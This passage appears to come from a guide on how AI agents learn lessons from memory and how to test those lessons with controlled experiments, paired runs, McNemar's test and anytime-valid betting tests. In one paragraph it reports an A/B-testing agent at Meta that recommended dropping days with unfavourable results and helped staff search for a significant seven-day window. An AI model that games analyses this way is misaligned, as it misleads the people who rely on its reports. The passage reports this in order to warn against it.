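When the better tool had failed by chance, models with the resulting lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. With an irrelevant fact instead of the lesson, they did so in 0.4% of cases. A lesson from a version of the same run that had succeeded also gave 0.4%. News of a failure might make a model switch tools even without a lesson, so Nakayashiki's main measure subtracts that effect:

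(Y[failure, lesson] − Y[success, lesson]) − (Y[failure, irrelevant fact] − Y[success, irrelevant fact])

Y is the share of cases in which the models chose the worse tool. The result is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6.

Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points with those logs and 18.1 points with the rest. Without that statement, it may be reasonable to suspect that the tool is still broken, so only the 4.2-point effect measures choices that were clear mistakes. Even so, the lesson contained no information about the tools that the model didn't already have.

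Lessons from lucky successes did much less damage. When the worse tool had happened to succeed, the effect was 0.2 points (−0.1 to 0.5), and models chose that tool in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki suggests that the difference may arise because ReasoningBank's instruction for failures presupposes that the agent did something wrong. The study didn't test this explanation directly, and the scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool.

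Two changes to the instructions did help on average. One added a note of three sentences asking the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand. This lowered the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other change used a single instruction for successes and failures, and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%, though it is unclear which of its two parts deserves the credit. The averages also hide large differences between models:

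| Model | Irrelevant fact | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, added note | Lesson, single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
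| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Each model read only its own lessons, so the table can't show whether Qwen 3.8 Max writes worse lessons than Claude Opus 5.5 or follows them less critically. The lessons give some idea of what went wrong. In one world, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that a tool with this record fails in about one run out of eight, and advised staying with it. In another, Qwen 3.8 Max advised that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. That is sensible advice for the rest of that run, but in the next session the model quoted it as a reason to start a new run with the worse tool.

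Nakayashiki also tried a memory entry that instructed the model to use the worse tool, without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never followed it and Grok 4.7 almost never did, but their own lessons misled both models in more than 10% of cases. A developer who tested these models only with such instructions would have missed the problem.

It is hard to say how often this happens to working agents, because the models in the study only had to name a tool and had a reliable log, which real agents often lack. Every model with a lesson from a failure also saw that failure in the report of the previous run or its opposite, and no control repeated the failure without advice, so the damage may come partly from mentioning the failure twice. Both remedies also need a harder test, because no tool in the study really broke. An agent with permission to change nothing might miss a real fault. Nobody has replicated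 the study, and language models did most of the work on it, including the reviews.

### Confounding

Confounding arises when something else affects both which strategy the agent uses and how the run turns out. In the travel agent's earlier logs, confounding made a useless rule look helpful, but it can also make the worse of two strategies look better. Suppose the agent can search for flights on the airlines' own sites or on a comparison site. It mostly uses the airlines' sites for direct flights, which are easier to book. These counts are invented:

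| Request | Airlines' own sites | Comparison site |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | 68 of 80 succeed (85%) | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) |
| Flight with a connection | 8 of 20 succeed (40%) | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) |
| All requests | 76 of 100 succeed (76%) | 58 of 100 succeed (58%) |

A model that reads all 200 trajectories could easily write "search the airlines' own sites", because those runs succeeded 18 percentage points more often. Yet the comparison site did better on both kinds of request. A fair comparison needs the success rate that each strategy s would have on the same mix of requests:

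P(success if the agent always uses s) = Σ P(success | s, c) × P(c)

Here c is the kind of request, and the sum runs over both kinds. Half of the 200 requests were for direct flights, so the airlines' sites would succeed in 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 40% = 62.5% of cases, and the comparison site in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. Following the lesson would therefore mean using the strategy that is 7.5 percentage points worse.

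This correction works only if the harness records each request's type and no hidden factor influences both the strategy and the outcome. We can't split the table by a factor we didn't record. An A/B test avoids this problem by picking the strategy at random.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies how such misleading patterns work in agents' memories. One example comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. When the task is to heat something and put it away, the memory system retrieves old runs that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. An agent can therefore learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved memory mentions one. This habit works for heating tasks but fails if the system retrieves a memory that mentions a microwave when the agent is supposed to be cooling a mug.

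Choosing which runs to store can also produce wrong lessons. Suppose price and duration are unrelated, and the travel agent has made 100 bookings, with 25 in each of four groups: cheap and short, cheap and long, expensive and short, expensive and long. It stores a run only if the customer praised the booking, and customers praise any flight that is cheap or short. The memory then contains 75 bookings, in which half of the cheap flights and all of the expensive ones are short. A model reading this memory would infer that short flights cost more, although price and duration are unrelated in the full record. Statisticians call this collider bias. It can affect any memory that keeps only successful runs, because runs can succeed for different reasons.

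To measure these effects, *The Trap of Trajectory* describes a benchmark built from four existing collections of tasks, which cover housework, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. The experiments combined four memory systems with three open-weight models. Memory made the agents more accurate on the original tasks, but it also made them rely much more on misleading patterns when the memory contained them. According to the paper, this happens because retrieval selects both useful and misleading entries by how closely they match the task. In most comparisons, the agents had the most trouble with hidden causes. A single misleading entry could lower accuracy for several later steps.

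These figures don't show how often memory misleads agents in ordinary use, because the benchmark's queries were designed to trigger the problem. Some increase was also inevitable, since an agent without memory can't retrieve anything misleading. The paper proposes a filter called CAMEL, which removes the part of each entry's embedding that only reflects the shared context. It then ranks an entry lower if its match depends on that part. According to the paper, this made agents rely less on all three kinds of misleading pattern (those from recorded causes, hidden causes and collider bias) without reducing their accuracy on ordinary tasks.

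Confounding is a particular problem in an agent's memory because the agent acts on its lessons, and its actions produce the next trajectories. Suppose the travel agent adopts the lesson about the airlines' own sites and follows it for every request. Its overall success rate falls from 67% (134 of 200) to 62.5%. Over a couple of hundred runs, that 4.5-point drop can easily be mistaken for noise or a spell of difficult customers. And because the agent no longer uses the comparison site, it gets no new evidence that the site was better.

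Even a useless lesson can appear to work. Suppose a harness adds one to a lesson's count after each success and subtracts one after each failure. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time with or without the lesson, 50 runs will produce about 30 successes and 20 failures, and the count will rise by about ten. The count then reflects how easy the tasks are rather than whether the lesson helps.

### Misdiagnosis

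A model can also misread why a run failed. About half of the diagnoses that Ma and colleagues tested did not hold up, but testing gave the agents a chance to find that out. An agent that stores a wrong diagnosis without testing it may repeat the same mistake many times.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for such cases in old logs of Reflexion, whose agent rereads its own written reflections on failed attempts. The agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model long out of date, on tasks from ALFWorld. After each attempt, it learned only whether it had succeeded. They counted the agent as stuck on a task if at least half of its reflections after the first were nearly identical to earlier ones. It was stuck on 16 of the 50 tasks for which it had written any reflections.

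None of the agent's 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the object that the task was about. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the environment repeated the correct task at the start of every attempt. A result this extreme might have a simpler explanation, such as a mismatch between the logs and the task names, but the paper doesn't report checking for one.

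To find out whether the false memories did any harm, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again, erasing the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt that had previously taken it seven and eight attempts. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts. The direct evidence of harm therefore comes from two tasks, and the agent may not have been good enough to solve the rest.

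The paper's table makes those 14 tasks harder to interpret. It lists how many attempts the agent needed to solve each of the 16 tasks in the original logs, from 2 to 14, but also counts all 16 as unsolved without explaining why. If the listed numbers are right, the agent solved ten of the 14 within ten attempts when it had the false memories, and none of them when it had no memories.

Dixit and colleagues blame the feedback, because an agent told only that it failed has to guess which of its many steps was wrong, and a language model can always produce a plausible guess. They therefore replaced part of the guessing with a small program that searched the log for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating. The prompt for the next reflection listed these failures and restated the task. With this help, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object and the agent repeated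 itself much less, but it solved only 3 of the 16 tasks.

GPT-4o mini, a slightly newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without the program's help, but solved only 2 of the 16. So an agent may be unable to do a task even when it knows what the task is.

The logs also included programming problems, where the agent could see which test its code had failed. It got stuck on 17% of the programming problems it had reflected on, compared with 32% of tasks in ALFWorld and 82% in a simulated online shop. This fits the idea that detailed feedback leads to better diagnoses, but the comparison is confounded because programming differs from shopping in much more than the feedback.

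In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure, which they call the self-confirmation trap. An agent makes a mistake, defends it when reflecting, and stores it as advice. In their example, customers are not allowed to pay for reservation changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to do so and gets an error. It decides that it must have done the steps in the wrong order and stores the advice to reorder them and try again, which still recommends the forbidden payment. A record of only the failed payment would not count as a trap, since it doesn't recommend repeating the mistake.

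Zhu and colleagues' remedy, called execute, distil, verify (EDV), divides the work among three models. Two of them attempt the task twice each, without seeing each other's work. The third compares all four trajectories and proposes lessons. Because it made no attempts, it can't favor its own. The first two models then review each lesson separately, using all the trajectories and the rules, and the system stores the lesson only if both approve it.

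Three people then judged lessons from a set of customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, without knowing which system had produced each lesson. They found the self-confirmation trap in 22% of the lessons that an agent wrote by reflecting on a single run of its own, 11% of those from the version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts, and 5% of those from EDV. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons each system produced, so these percentages could be based on small samples.

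The review stage removed most of the wrong lessons but also some correct ones. Of every 100 proposed lessons, about 80 were correct. The two reviewers together kept about 66 of these and let through two or three of the 20 wrong ones. A second reviewer is useful only when it makes different mistakes from the first, and the two did so here. On its own, one reviewer would have let through 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 13% of the wrong lessons (0.40 × 0.32), and they actually both missed 12%.

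Wrong lessons also affected what the agent did later. Zhu and colleagues chose new tasks for which the memory returned a lesson confirmed to be bad, and ran the agent 60 times each with the bad lesson, without it and with a corrected version. The agent repeated the mistake in 50% of runs with the bad lesson, 30% without it and 20% with the correction. Its success rates were 40%, 55% and 65%, respectively. Because the agent often made the mistake even without the bad lesson, correcting a bad lesson may be more useful than deleting it. Many of the 60 runs may have repeated the same few tasks, and Zhu and colleagues limit their claims to the cases they selected.

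Across all the shop tasks, adding the review raised the agent's success rate only from 87.1% to 88.6%. Most of the lessons were already correct, and the agent solved 82.2% of the tasks with no memory, so bad lessons could do little damage. The reviewers also judge a lesson only from existing trajectories, without rerunning the task to see whether the advice works. Two models that misread a rule in the same way will approve the same bad lesson.

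### Over-generalisation

A lesson can describe one run accurately and still be bad advice for the next. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an early version of its memory system. The agent worked on a copy of GitLab, a website where programmers keep software projects. One task was to find which projects with more than 100 stars (a sort of public bookmark) a certain user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lessons could see this answer and advised the agent to return N/A if no project had enough stars.

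Taken literally, the advice is correct. But it doesn't explain how to check whether any project has enough stars, and the answer stands out more than the rest of the lesson. The memory system retrieved this lesson for three similar tasks, whose correct answers did name projects. The agent answered N/A to all three and failed each one in all eight attempts.

A later version of Hippo produced a different lesson from the original task. The new lesson was to open the list of projects, select the user's own, sort them by stars and check the numbers. With it, the agent solved the same three tasks in every attempt, along with a fourth. Song and colleagues had made two changes in between: the lesson writer no longer had access to the correct answer, and it no longer treated lucky successes as examples to follow. They note that the comparison can't show which change mattered. Both lessons came from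 the same task, but the first contained the result of one search, while the second contained the method, which also works when the result is different.

To prevent over-generalisation, Hippo runs each task eight times and compares the attempts, and it states explicitly when each lesson applies. The comparison seems to matter a great deal. In tests on WebArena with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent succeeded in 64.2% of attempts without memory. Lessons from separate summaries of the attempts lowered this rate to 61.3%, while lessons from comparing the attempts raised it to 70.1%. The two methods may also have produced lessons that differed in number and length, so comparing the attempts might not explain the whole difference.

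Stating when a lesson applies can also settle disagreements between lessons. In one WebArena task, the agent had to find which customer of a shop had completed the most orders. After eight attempts, some reflections recommended a general report of orders per customer, while another required a list of only completed orders. The general report counts cancelled orders as well as completed ones, but it happened to give the right name. Hippo combined the reflections into one lesson, that the report is suitable only when orders of every status count. In a later task, the agent had to find the customer with the second-most completed orders. It succeeded in all eight attempts with this lesson, and in two of eight without memory.

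However, a model has to write the statement of when a lesson applies, and it can get that wrong too. In another case, the agent had to calculate how much a customer had spent on food, and it failed every attempt. From diagnoses of these failures, Hippo learned to add each item's share of the shipping costs. With this lesson, the agent answered a question about home decoration correctly in all eight attempts, whereas without memory it had left out $5 of shipping every time. For another spending question, the agent retrieved the same lesson and again divided the shipping equally among the items, but this was wrong, and it failed all eight attempts, as it had without the lesson. Both questions seemed to match the lesson's description, and Song and colleagues found the difference only by running the agent on each question with and without the memory.

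## Comparing two strategies in a controlled test

Song and colleagues found the limits of Hippo's lesson about shipping costs by running the agent on the same questions with and without the lesson. An agent can test any strategy this way, as long as it can switch the strategy on and off and a verifier can score the runs. The agent first states what it expects and how it will measure the result. It then prepares two versions that differ in one respect and gives both comparable tasks. It stops the test by a rule it chose in advance, then decides between the versions.

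### Fixing the plan

For the travel agent, the hypothesis might be that reading the calendar before searching for fares produces more bookings that fit the customer's dates, budget and calendar. The metric is the share of such bookings, as scored by the verifier. The plan also includes the smallest worthwhile gain (say, five percentage points), the kinds of request to test, the stopping rule, and the result that would lead the agent to adopt the candidate.

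The agent should choose the metric before the test because a test usually produces many numbers. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designs strategies for recommendation systems and judges them in live A/B tests. For one strategy, the paper lists changes in nine measures. The interval was entirely above zero for four and included zero for the other five. That strategy may well be an improvement, but even a strategy with no effect on nine independent measures would have a 37% chance of looking significant on at least one at the 5% level.

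Agents can make this problem worse. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe an agent that helps Meta's staff with A/B tests of the company's products. In several sessions, it recommended leaving out days with unfavourable results. Some employees also asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, and such requests occasionally worked. A search like this would take an analyst hours but takes the agent seconds, so people can try many more metrics and periods until one looks good by chance. Meta now audits finished sessions for such searches. People may still search all the data for faults, but Daley and colleagues say that a launch decision should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration the team fixed before the test. They also leave the arithmetic to ordinary code, so the model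 chooses which analyses to run but computes none of the reported numbers.

The plan also has to settle the mix of tasks. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, defines the quantity to measure as

Δ = Σ qⱼδⱼ

where δⱼ is the candidate's advantage on tasks of kind j, and qⱼ is the share of such tasks in the work the agent will actually do. Suppose that reading the calendar first raises the success rate by 10 points for flexible customers but lowers it by 5 points for customers with fixed dates. In a test with equal numbers of both, the candidate gains 2.5 points. If 80% of real customers have fixed dates, the true effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 points, and the agent would get worse by adopting the winner. The simplest remedy is to draw the test requests from the mix that the agent expects to face.

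A controlled test should keep everything except the strategy the same, including the computing resources. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. To compare harnesses fairly, *MedicalHarness* (2026) keeps the tasks, exact model version, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds fixed. The harnesses still differ in their prompts, tools and retry rules, so the comparison can show which harness works better but not which part is responsible.

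Adding even one lesson can change two things at once, because a lesson from an earlier attempt may contain both advice and a useful detail of that attempt, such as a file name. Either could help the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends at least three arms for a test of memory. One agent has the lesson, another has no memory, and the third can be an agent that reads the raw record of the earlier attempt. If the agent with the raw record does as well as the one with the lesson, writing the lesson added nothing.

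### Random assignment and paired runs

A travel agent with real customers can handle each request only once, so it has to pick a strategy at random for each one. If customers return and the agent remembers them, it should pick once per customer instead. Otherwise, a customer's second request may start from notes the agent made while using the other strategy.

Random assignment takes many runs. Suppose the incumbent succeeds 60% of the time and the candidate 65%. With n runs of each, the standard error of the measured difference is √(V/n), where V is the sum of the variances of a single run:

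V = 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.4675

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The agent also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. About 80% of estimates exceed the true difference minus 0.84 standard errors, so the true difference δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving δ = 2.80 × √(V/n) for n gives

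n = 2.80² × V / δ² = 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The agent therefore needs about 1,470 requests for each strategy, or 2,940 in total, to reliably detect a five-point gain. With 20 requests for each, as in its earlier test, it could reliably detect only a jump from 60% to roughly 94%.

In a simulated booking system, the agent can run both strategies on every request. Suppose the results come out like this (invented) example:

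| | Incumbent succeeds | Incumbent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate succeeds | 55% of requests | 10% of requests |
| Candidate fails | 5% of requests | 30% of requests |

The success rates are still 65% and 60%. The strategies have different results on only 15% of the requests, and these are the discordant pairs. For each request, let D be the candidate's result minus the incumbent's, with success as 1 and failure as 0. D is +1 for 10% of requests, −1 for 5%, and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.05, the difference between the success rates. D² is 1 for the discordant pairs and 0 for all the others, so its average is 0.15. The variance of D is the average of D² minus the square of the average of D:

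Var(D) = 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475

Substituting this for V gives 7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.05² ≈ 460 requests. Each request needs two runs, so the test needs about 920 runs instead of 2,940.

Pairing helps because some requests are hard for both strategies and others are easy for both. If A and B are the two results on the same request, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the strategies tend to succeed and fail on the same requests. Taking the difference within each request removes most of the variation in difficulty, which would otherwise add noise to both success rates.

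How much pairing reduces the number of requests needed depends on how often the two strategies give the same result. If their results were independent, 47% of pairs would be discordant and the agent would still need about 1,470 requests, each run twice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses the same success rates but a correlation of 0.30 between the results, which corresponds to about 33% discordant pairs, and arrives at 1,028 tasks. In the paper's 40 comparisons of language models on public question sets, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

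The savings may be smaller for agents, because their results vary from run to run. An agent might always succeed on 50% of requests, never on 30%, and half the time on the remaining 20%. If it ran every request twice with the same strategy, 10% of the pairs would be discordant by chance alone. A short pilot can estimate the share of discordant pairs before the agent decides how many requests to run.

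The formula is easy to misuse. Kotawala shows that three common textbook formulas and calculators give a sample size of 736 for success rates of 65% and 60% because they include the variance of only one arm. Multiplying that by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing gives 515, half the correct number.

A large set of similar tasks can also contain less information than its size suggests. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models differed by 6.6 points, mostly because of their results on particular subjects. Detecting this difference seemed to require 432 questions, but the number rose to 13,621 after he accounted for the uneven results across subjects. If the travel agent tests 460 requests that all involve the same three airlines, it learns little about other airlines.

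Smaller gains require much larger tests to detect. With the same 15% of discordant pairs, detecting a gain of 2.5 points takes about 1,870 paired requests, four times as many as a gain of five. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published improvements of two or three points may be noise, and a typical benchmark of a few hundred tasks is too small to determine whether they are.

### Counting wins and losses

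After the paired runs, the agent can set aside the requests on which both strategies succeeded or both failed, since these don't favour either one. Each remaining request counts as a win if only the candidate succeeded and a loss if only the incumbent did. If the strategies are equally good, each of these requests is as likely to be a win as a loss.

The exact McNemar test calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least this good. For w wins among m discordant pairs, the one-sided p-value is

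p = [C(m, w) + C(m, w + 1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2ᵐ

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of m. With eight wins and no losses, only one of the 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences is this good, so p = 1/256, or about 0.004. With five wins and three losses, 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 sequences are at least as good, so p = 93/256, or about 0.36. If both results came from 40 requests, the measured gains would be 20 and 5 percentage points. Greedy acceptance would adopt the candidate either way, although a worthless candidate would get at least five wins out of eight more than a third of the time.

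*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases, in which a new method succeeds on eight that the old method got wrong and fails on one that the old method got right. The success rate rises by (8 − 1)/20 = 35 percentage points. The one-sided p-value, which depends only on the nine cases where the methods' results differ, is 10/512, or about 0.02. With eight wins and no losses, it would be one-fifth as large.

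Software often replaces the coin-toss calculation with an approximation based on the chi-square distribution. *NeutronGym* (2026) avoids the approximation because it is unreliable with few discordant pairs, and reports the number of such pairs so that readers can see how few cases a result depends on. The choice of test can matter even in large samples. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximation gave p = 0.049 and the exact test p = 0.054, so an agent with a cutoff of 0.05 would adopt the better-scoring model only if it used the approximation.

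A p-value of 0.36 also doesn't show that the two strategies are equally good. With only eight discordant pairs, a candidate can be clearly better and still lose three of them.

### Looking at the results early

Because every run costs money, an agent has good reason to check the results along the way and stop when one strategy is ahead. But the usual p-value assumes a single test on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Suppose two strategies are equally good, and the agent tests the difference at the 5% level after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 requests, stopping as soon as it finds a significant one. Each look on its own has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of the five gives a false positive is about 14%. (With five independent samples it would be 23%, but here the later looks include the earlier data.)

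Each additional look at the results of a running test raises the chance of a false positive. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), looking 100 times produced false positives in 37.6% of studies. An agent that kept looking indefinitely would eventually get a significant result for any worthless candidate.

If the agent plans five equally spaced looks at the results, it can use a stricter cutoff of about 0.016 at each one, which keeps the overall rate of false positives at 5%. Medical trials often use plans of this kind. However, the agent has to fix the schedule before the test begins, which is awkward if its budget or the supply of requests is uncertain.

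### A test that can stop at any time

Another approach treats the test as a series of bets. The agent starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each discordant pair, it bets half of its current wealth that the candidate will win. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. Requests on which both strategies have the same result leave it unchanged. After w wins and l losses, the wealth is therefore

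W = 1.5ʷ × 0.5ˡ

The agent accepts the candidate as soon as W reaches 20.

| Losses | Wins needed | Wealth at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 11 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 13 | 24.3 |

Seven straight wins give 17.1, and nine wins with one loss give 19.2, so neither is quite enough. Five wins and three losses give 0.95, so the agent has lost a little of its initial wealth.

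If the strategies are equally good, these bets are fair, since each one multiplies the wealth by an average of ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. If the candidate is worse, the average factor is below 1. For example, if the candidate has a 40% chance of winning each discordant pair, the average factor is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. So an agent betting on a candidate that is no better can't expect to end with more than it started with, whatever stopping rule it uses.

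This limits how often it can be lucky. Suppose the agent stops when its wealth reaches 20 or when it runs out of requests, and let q be the probability that it reaches 20. Its average final wealth is then at least 20q, because the wealth can't be negative in the other cases. Since that average can't exceed 1, q can't exceed 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, which for any level α between 0 and 1 states

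P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

Here Wₜ is the wealth after t discordant pairs. If the wealth starts at 1, can't become negative and can't be expected to grow, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, a worthless candidate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. The agent can therefore check the wealth after every request and stop whenever it likes. In the simulation by Patra and Jha, a test based on the same principle gave false positives in 2.2% of studies with 100 checks each.

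Brannath and Fischer (2026) show in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that tests of this family are formally equivalent to the flexible designs that statisticians developed for clinical trials more than 30 years ago. The agent can change the size of its bet between pairs if it decides before seeing the next result. It can also stop at a wealth of, say, 12 and continue from there next week with new requests. With an ordinary p-value, adding requests after a disappointing result would invalidate the test.

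The requests still have to come in random order. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) requires the same for its own stopping method, and warns that choosing tasks based on earlier results, or a model that changes during the test, can make the decision to stop unreliable. Suppose the new strategy helps customers with flexible dates and harms those with fixed dates. If the flexible customers all come first, the new strategy could win eight pairs in a row and be in use before the agent tries it on a customer with fixed dates.

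Ville's inequality limits false positives, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will recognise a real improvement. If the agent bets half its wealth on each discordant pair, its wealth shrinks in the long run unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of those pairs. A candidate that wins 60% of them is better than the incumbent, but the agent will probably never accept it. In the example with 10% wins and 5% losses, the candidate wins two thirds of the discordant pairs. The agent's wealth then grows by about 4% per pair and takes roughly 76 pairs, or 510 requests, to reach 20. Betting a third of the wealth each time would shorten this to about 53 pairs, or 350 requests. These are typical figures, and an unlucky agent may need far more.

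*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses bets of half the wealth and a threshold of 20 for agents that keep changing themselves. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If the agent runs out of requests before reaching the threshold, it keeps the incumbent.

A test that can be stopped at any time also needs more questions when the gain is small. Kotawala calculated that a different betting test, used on a set of 12,032 questions, needs about 2.15 times as many questions as a test that checks the results only once to reach the same power. An agent that knows its budget and can wait until the end may do better with McNemar's test.

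### Memory, order and change

All these calculations assume that the two strategies don't affect each other's results, which is hard to guarantee when the agent has a memory. Suppose the two versions of the travel agent share a memory. The candidate reads the calendar first, succeeds, and records this as good practice. The incumbent then reads the lesson and starts doing the same, so the measured difference shrinks even though the candidate's strategy works.

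*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan et al., 2023) describes a similar problem in recommendation systems, called symbiosis bias. When two recommendation algorithms share their data, each learns partly from users' responses to the other. Data from a large live test confirmed that this changes the measured difference between the algorithms. Keeping the data separate reduces the bias but gives each algorithm less to learn from.

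The cleanest solution for an agent is to start every run from the same saved state. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) resets the agent's workspace this way, so that no run can use files left by an earlier one. In a paired test, the agent must also forget the first run of a request before starting the second, or it may remember the cheap flight it found. But if memory is reset for every run, the test measures only how well the agent uses what it already knows. If the candidate is a new way of writing lessons, both versions must work through a series of tasks, with each version building up its own memory.

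The order of the tasks in such a series matters. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tests a system that saves time by predicting what will come next in an agent's run. Across three orders of the same tasks, the system's accuracy varied by at most 1.6 percentage points without memory and by up to 4.4 points with it, from 38.0% when similar tasks were grouped to 42.4% when they were shuffled. On some benchmarks, the best kind of memory also changed with the order.

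Task order can also affect what an agent has learned by the end. In *The Past Is Prologue* (2026), ExpeL and another method trained on the same tasks in different orders, and their final memories gave noticeably different scores on the same programming problems. In *Evo-Memory* (2025), the results of simpler memory methods changed substantially depending on whether tasks went from easy to hard or from hard to easy.

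One solution is to give both versions the same sequence. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), each configuration of the agent's memory goes through 500 coding tasks in one fixed order, four times. This makes the comparison fair, but the winner might be different in another order. It is safer to run both versions through several random orders. The agent should treat each 500-task sequence as a single trial and compare total scores, because one bad lesson near the beginning can affect many later tasks.

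The model itself may change during a test, because many agents use models that run on another company's servers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 such services over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. All but three involved models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

An unannounced change to a model could reverse the result of a test. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on how a model that judges an agent's work influences the agent's preferences. The measured influence averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June, with the same procedure and the same named version of GPT-4o. The paper concludes that the provider must have updated the model without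 saying so. That is plausible, but it is only one case, and a software fault could also produce eight exact zeros.

Testing the incumbent one month and the candidate the next is therefore risky. If the agent alternates between them, or runs both on a request within a few minutes of each other, a change in the model or in air fares will affect both about equally. The agent should also choose at random which goes first. Otherwise, the same strategy would always run second, when the fare might have risen or the website might have slowed down since the first run.

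Outcomes can also arrive late. A customer may complain about a booking two weeks after the agent made it. Suppose 20% of bookings eventually lead to a complaint, whichever strategy the agent uses, and half of the complaints arrive within a week. If the incumbent's bookings are a month old and the candidate's are a week old, their complaint rates will be about 20% and 10%, and the candidate will look much better. The agent should count complaints over the same period for every booking, such as the first 30 days, and leave out bookings more recent than that. Similarly, Meta's agent first checks which dates' data have arrived, and requests results only for those dates.

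### Testing a lesson by removing it

An agent with a full memory can test a lesson by making a copy that lacks that lesson. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that had spent 30 hours on a simulated island. Thirteen agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, could walk, jump, and carry or throw objects, but had no assigned task. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes in text files.

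The researchers then gave each agent an hour for each of four goals and compared it with new agents whose memory files were empty. One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the 13 new ones. Because the two groups differed only in their notes, this shows that the notes as a whole helped, but not which notes mattered.

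Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's files. The edited copy and the intact one then made five one-hour attempts at each of the four goals. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but throwing a rock hard enough creates more. When one agent lost its notes on this technique, its average fell from six towers to two. Its scores on the other three goals didn't change, so the deletion hadn't made it worse in general.

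Another agent was bad at building towers. Its notes contained the false belief that stacking blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. Without this belief, it built significantly taller towers, so the test can also identify harmful lessons.

A third agent had discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown in the middle of a jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. With its notes on the technique, the agent normally took 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest peak. Without them, it took 19 minutes. But when the goal was to get more objects onto the peak, the agent did better without the notes, probably because it went back to carrying objects up, which was slower but more reliable. An agent that tested this lesson on only one of the two goals would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

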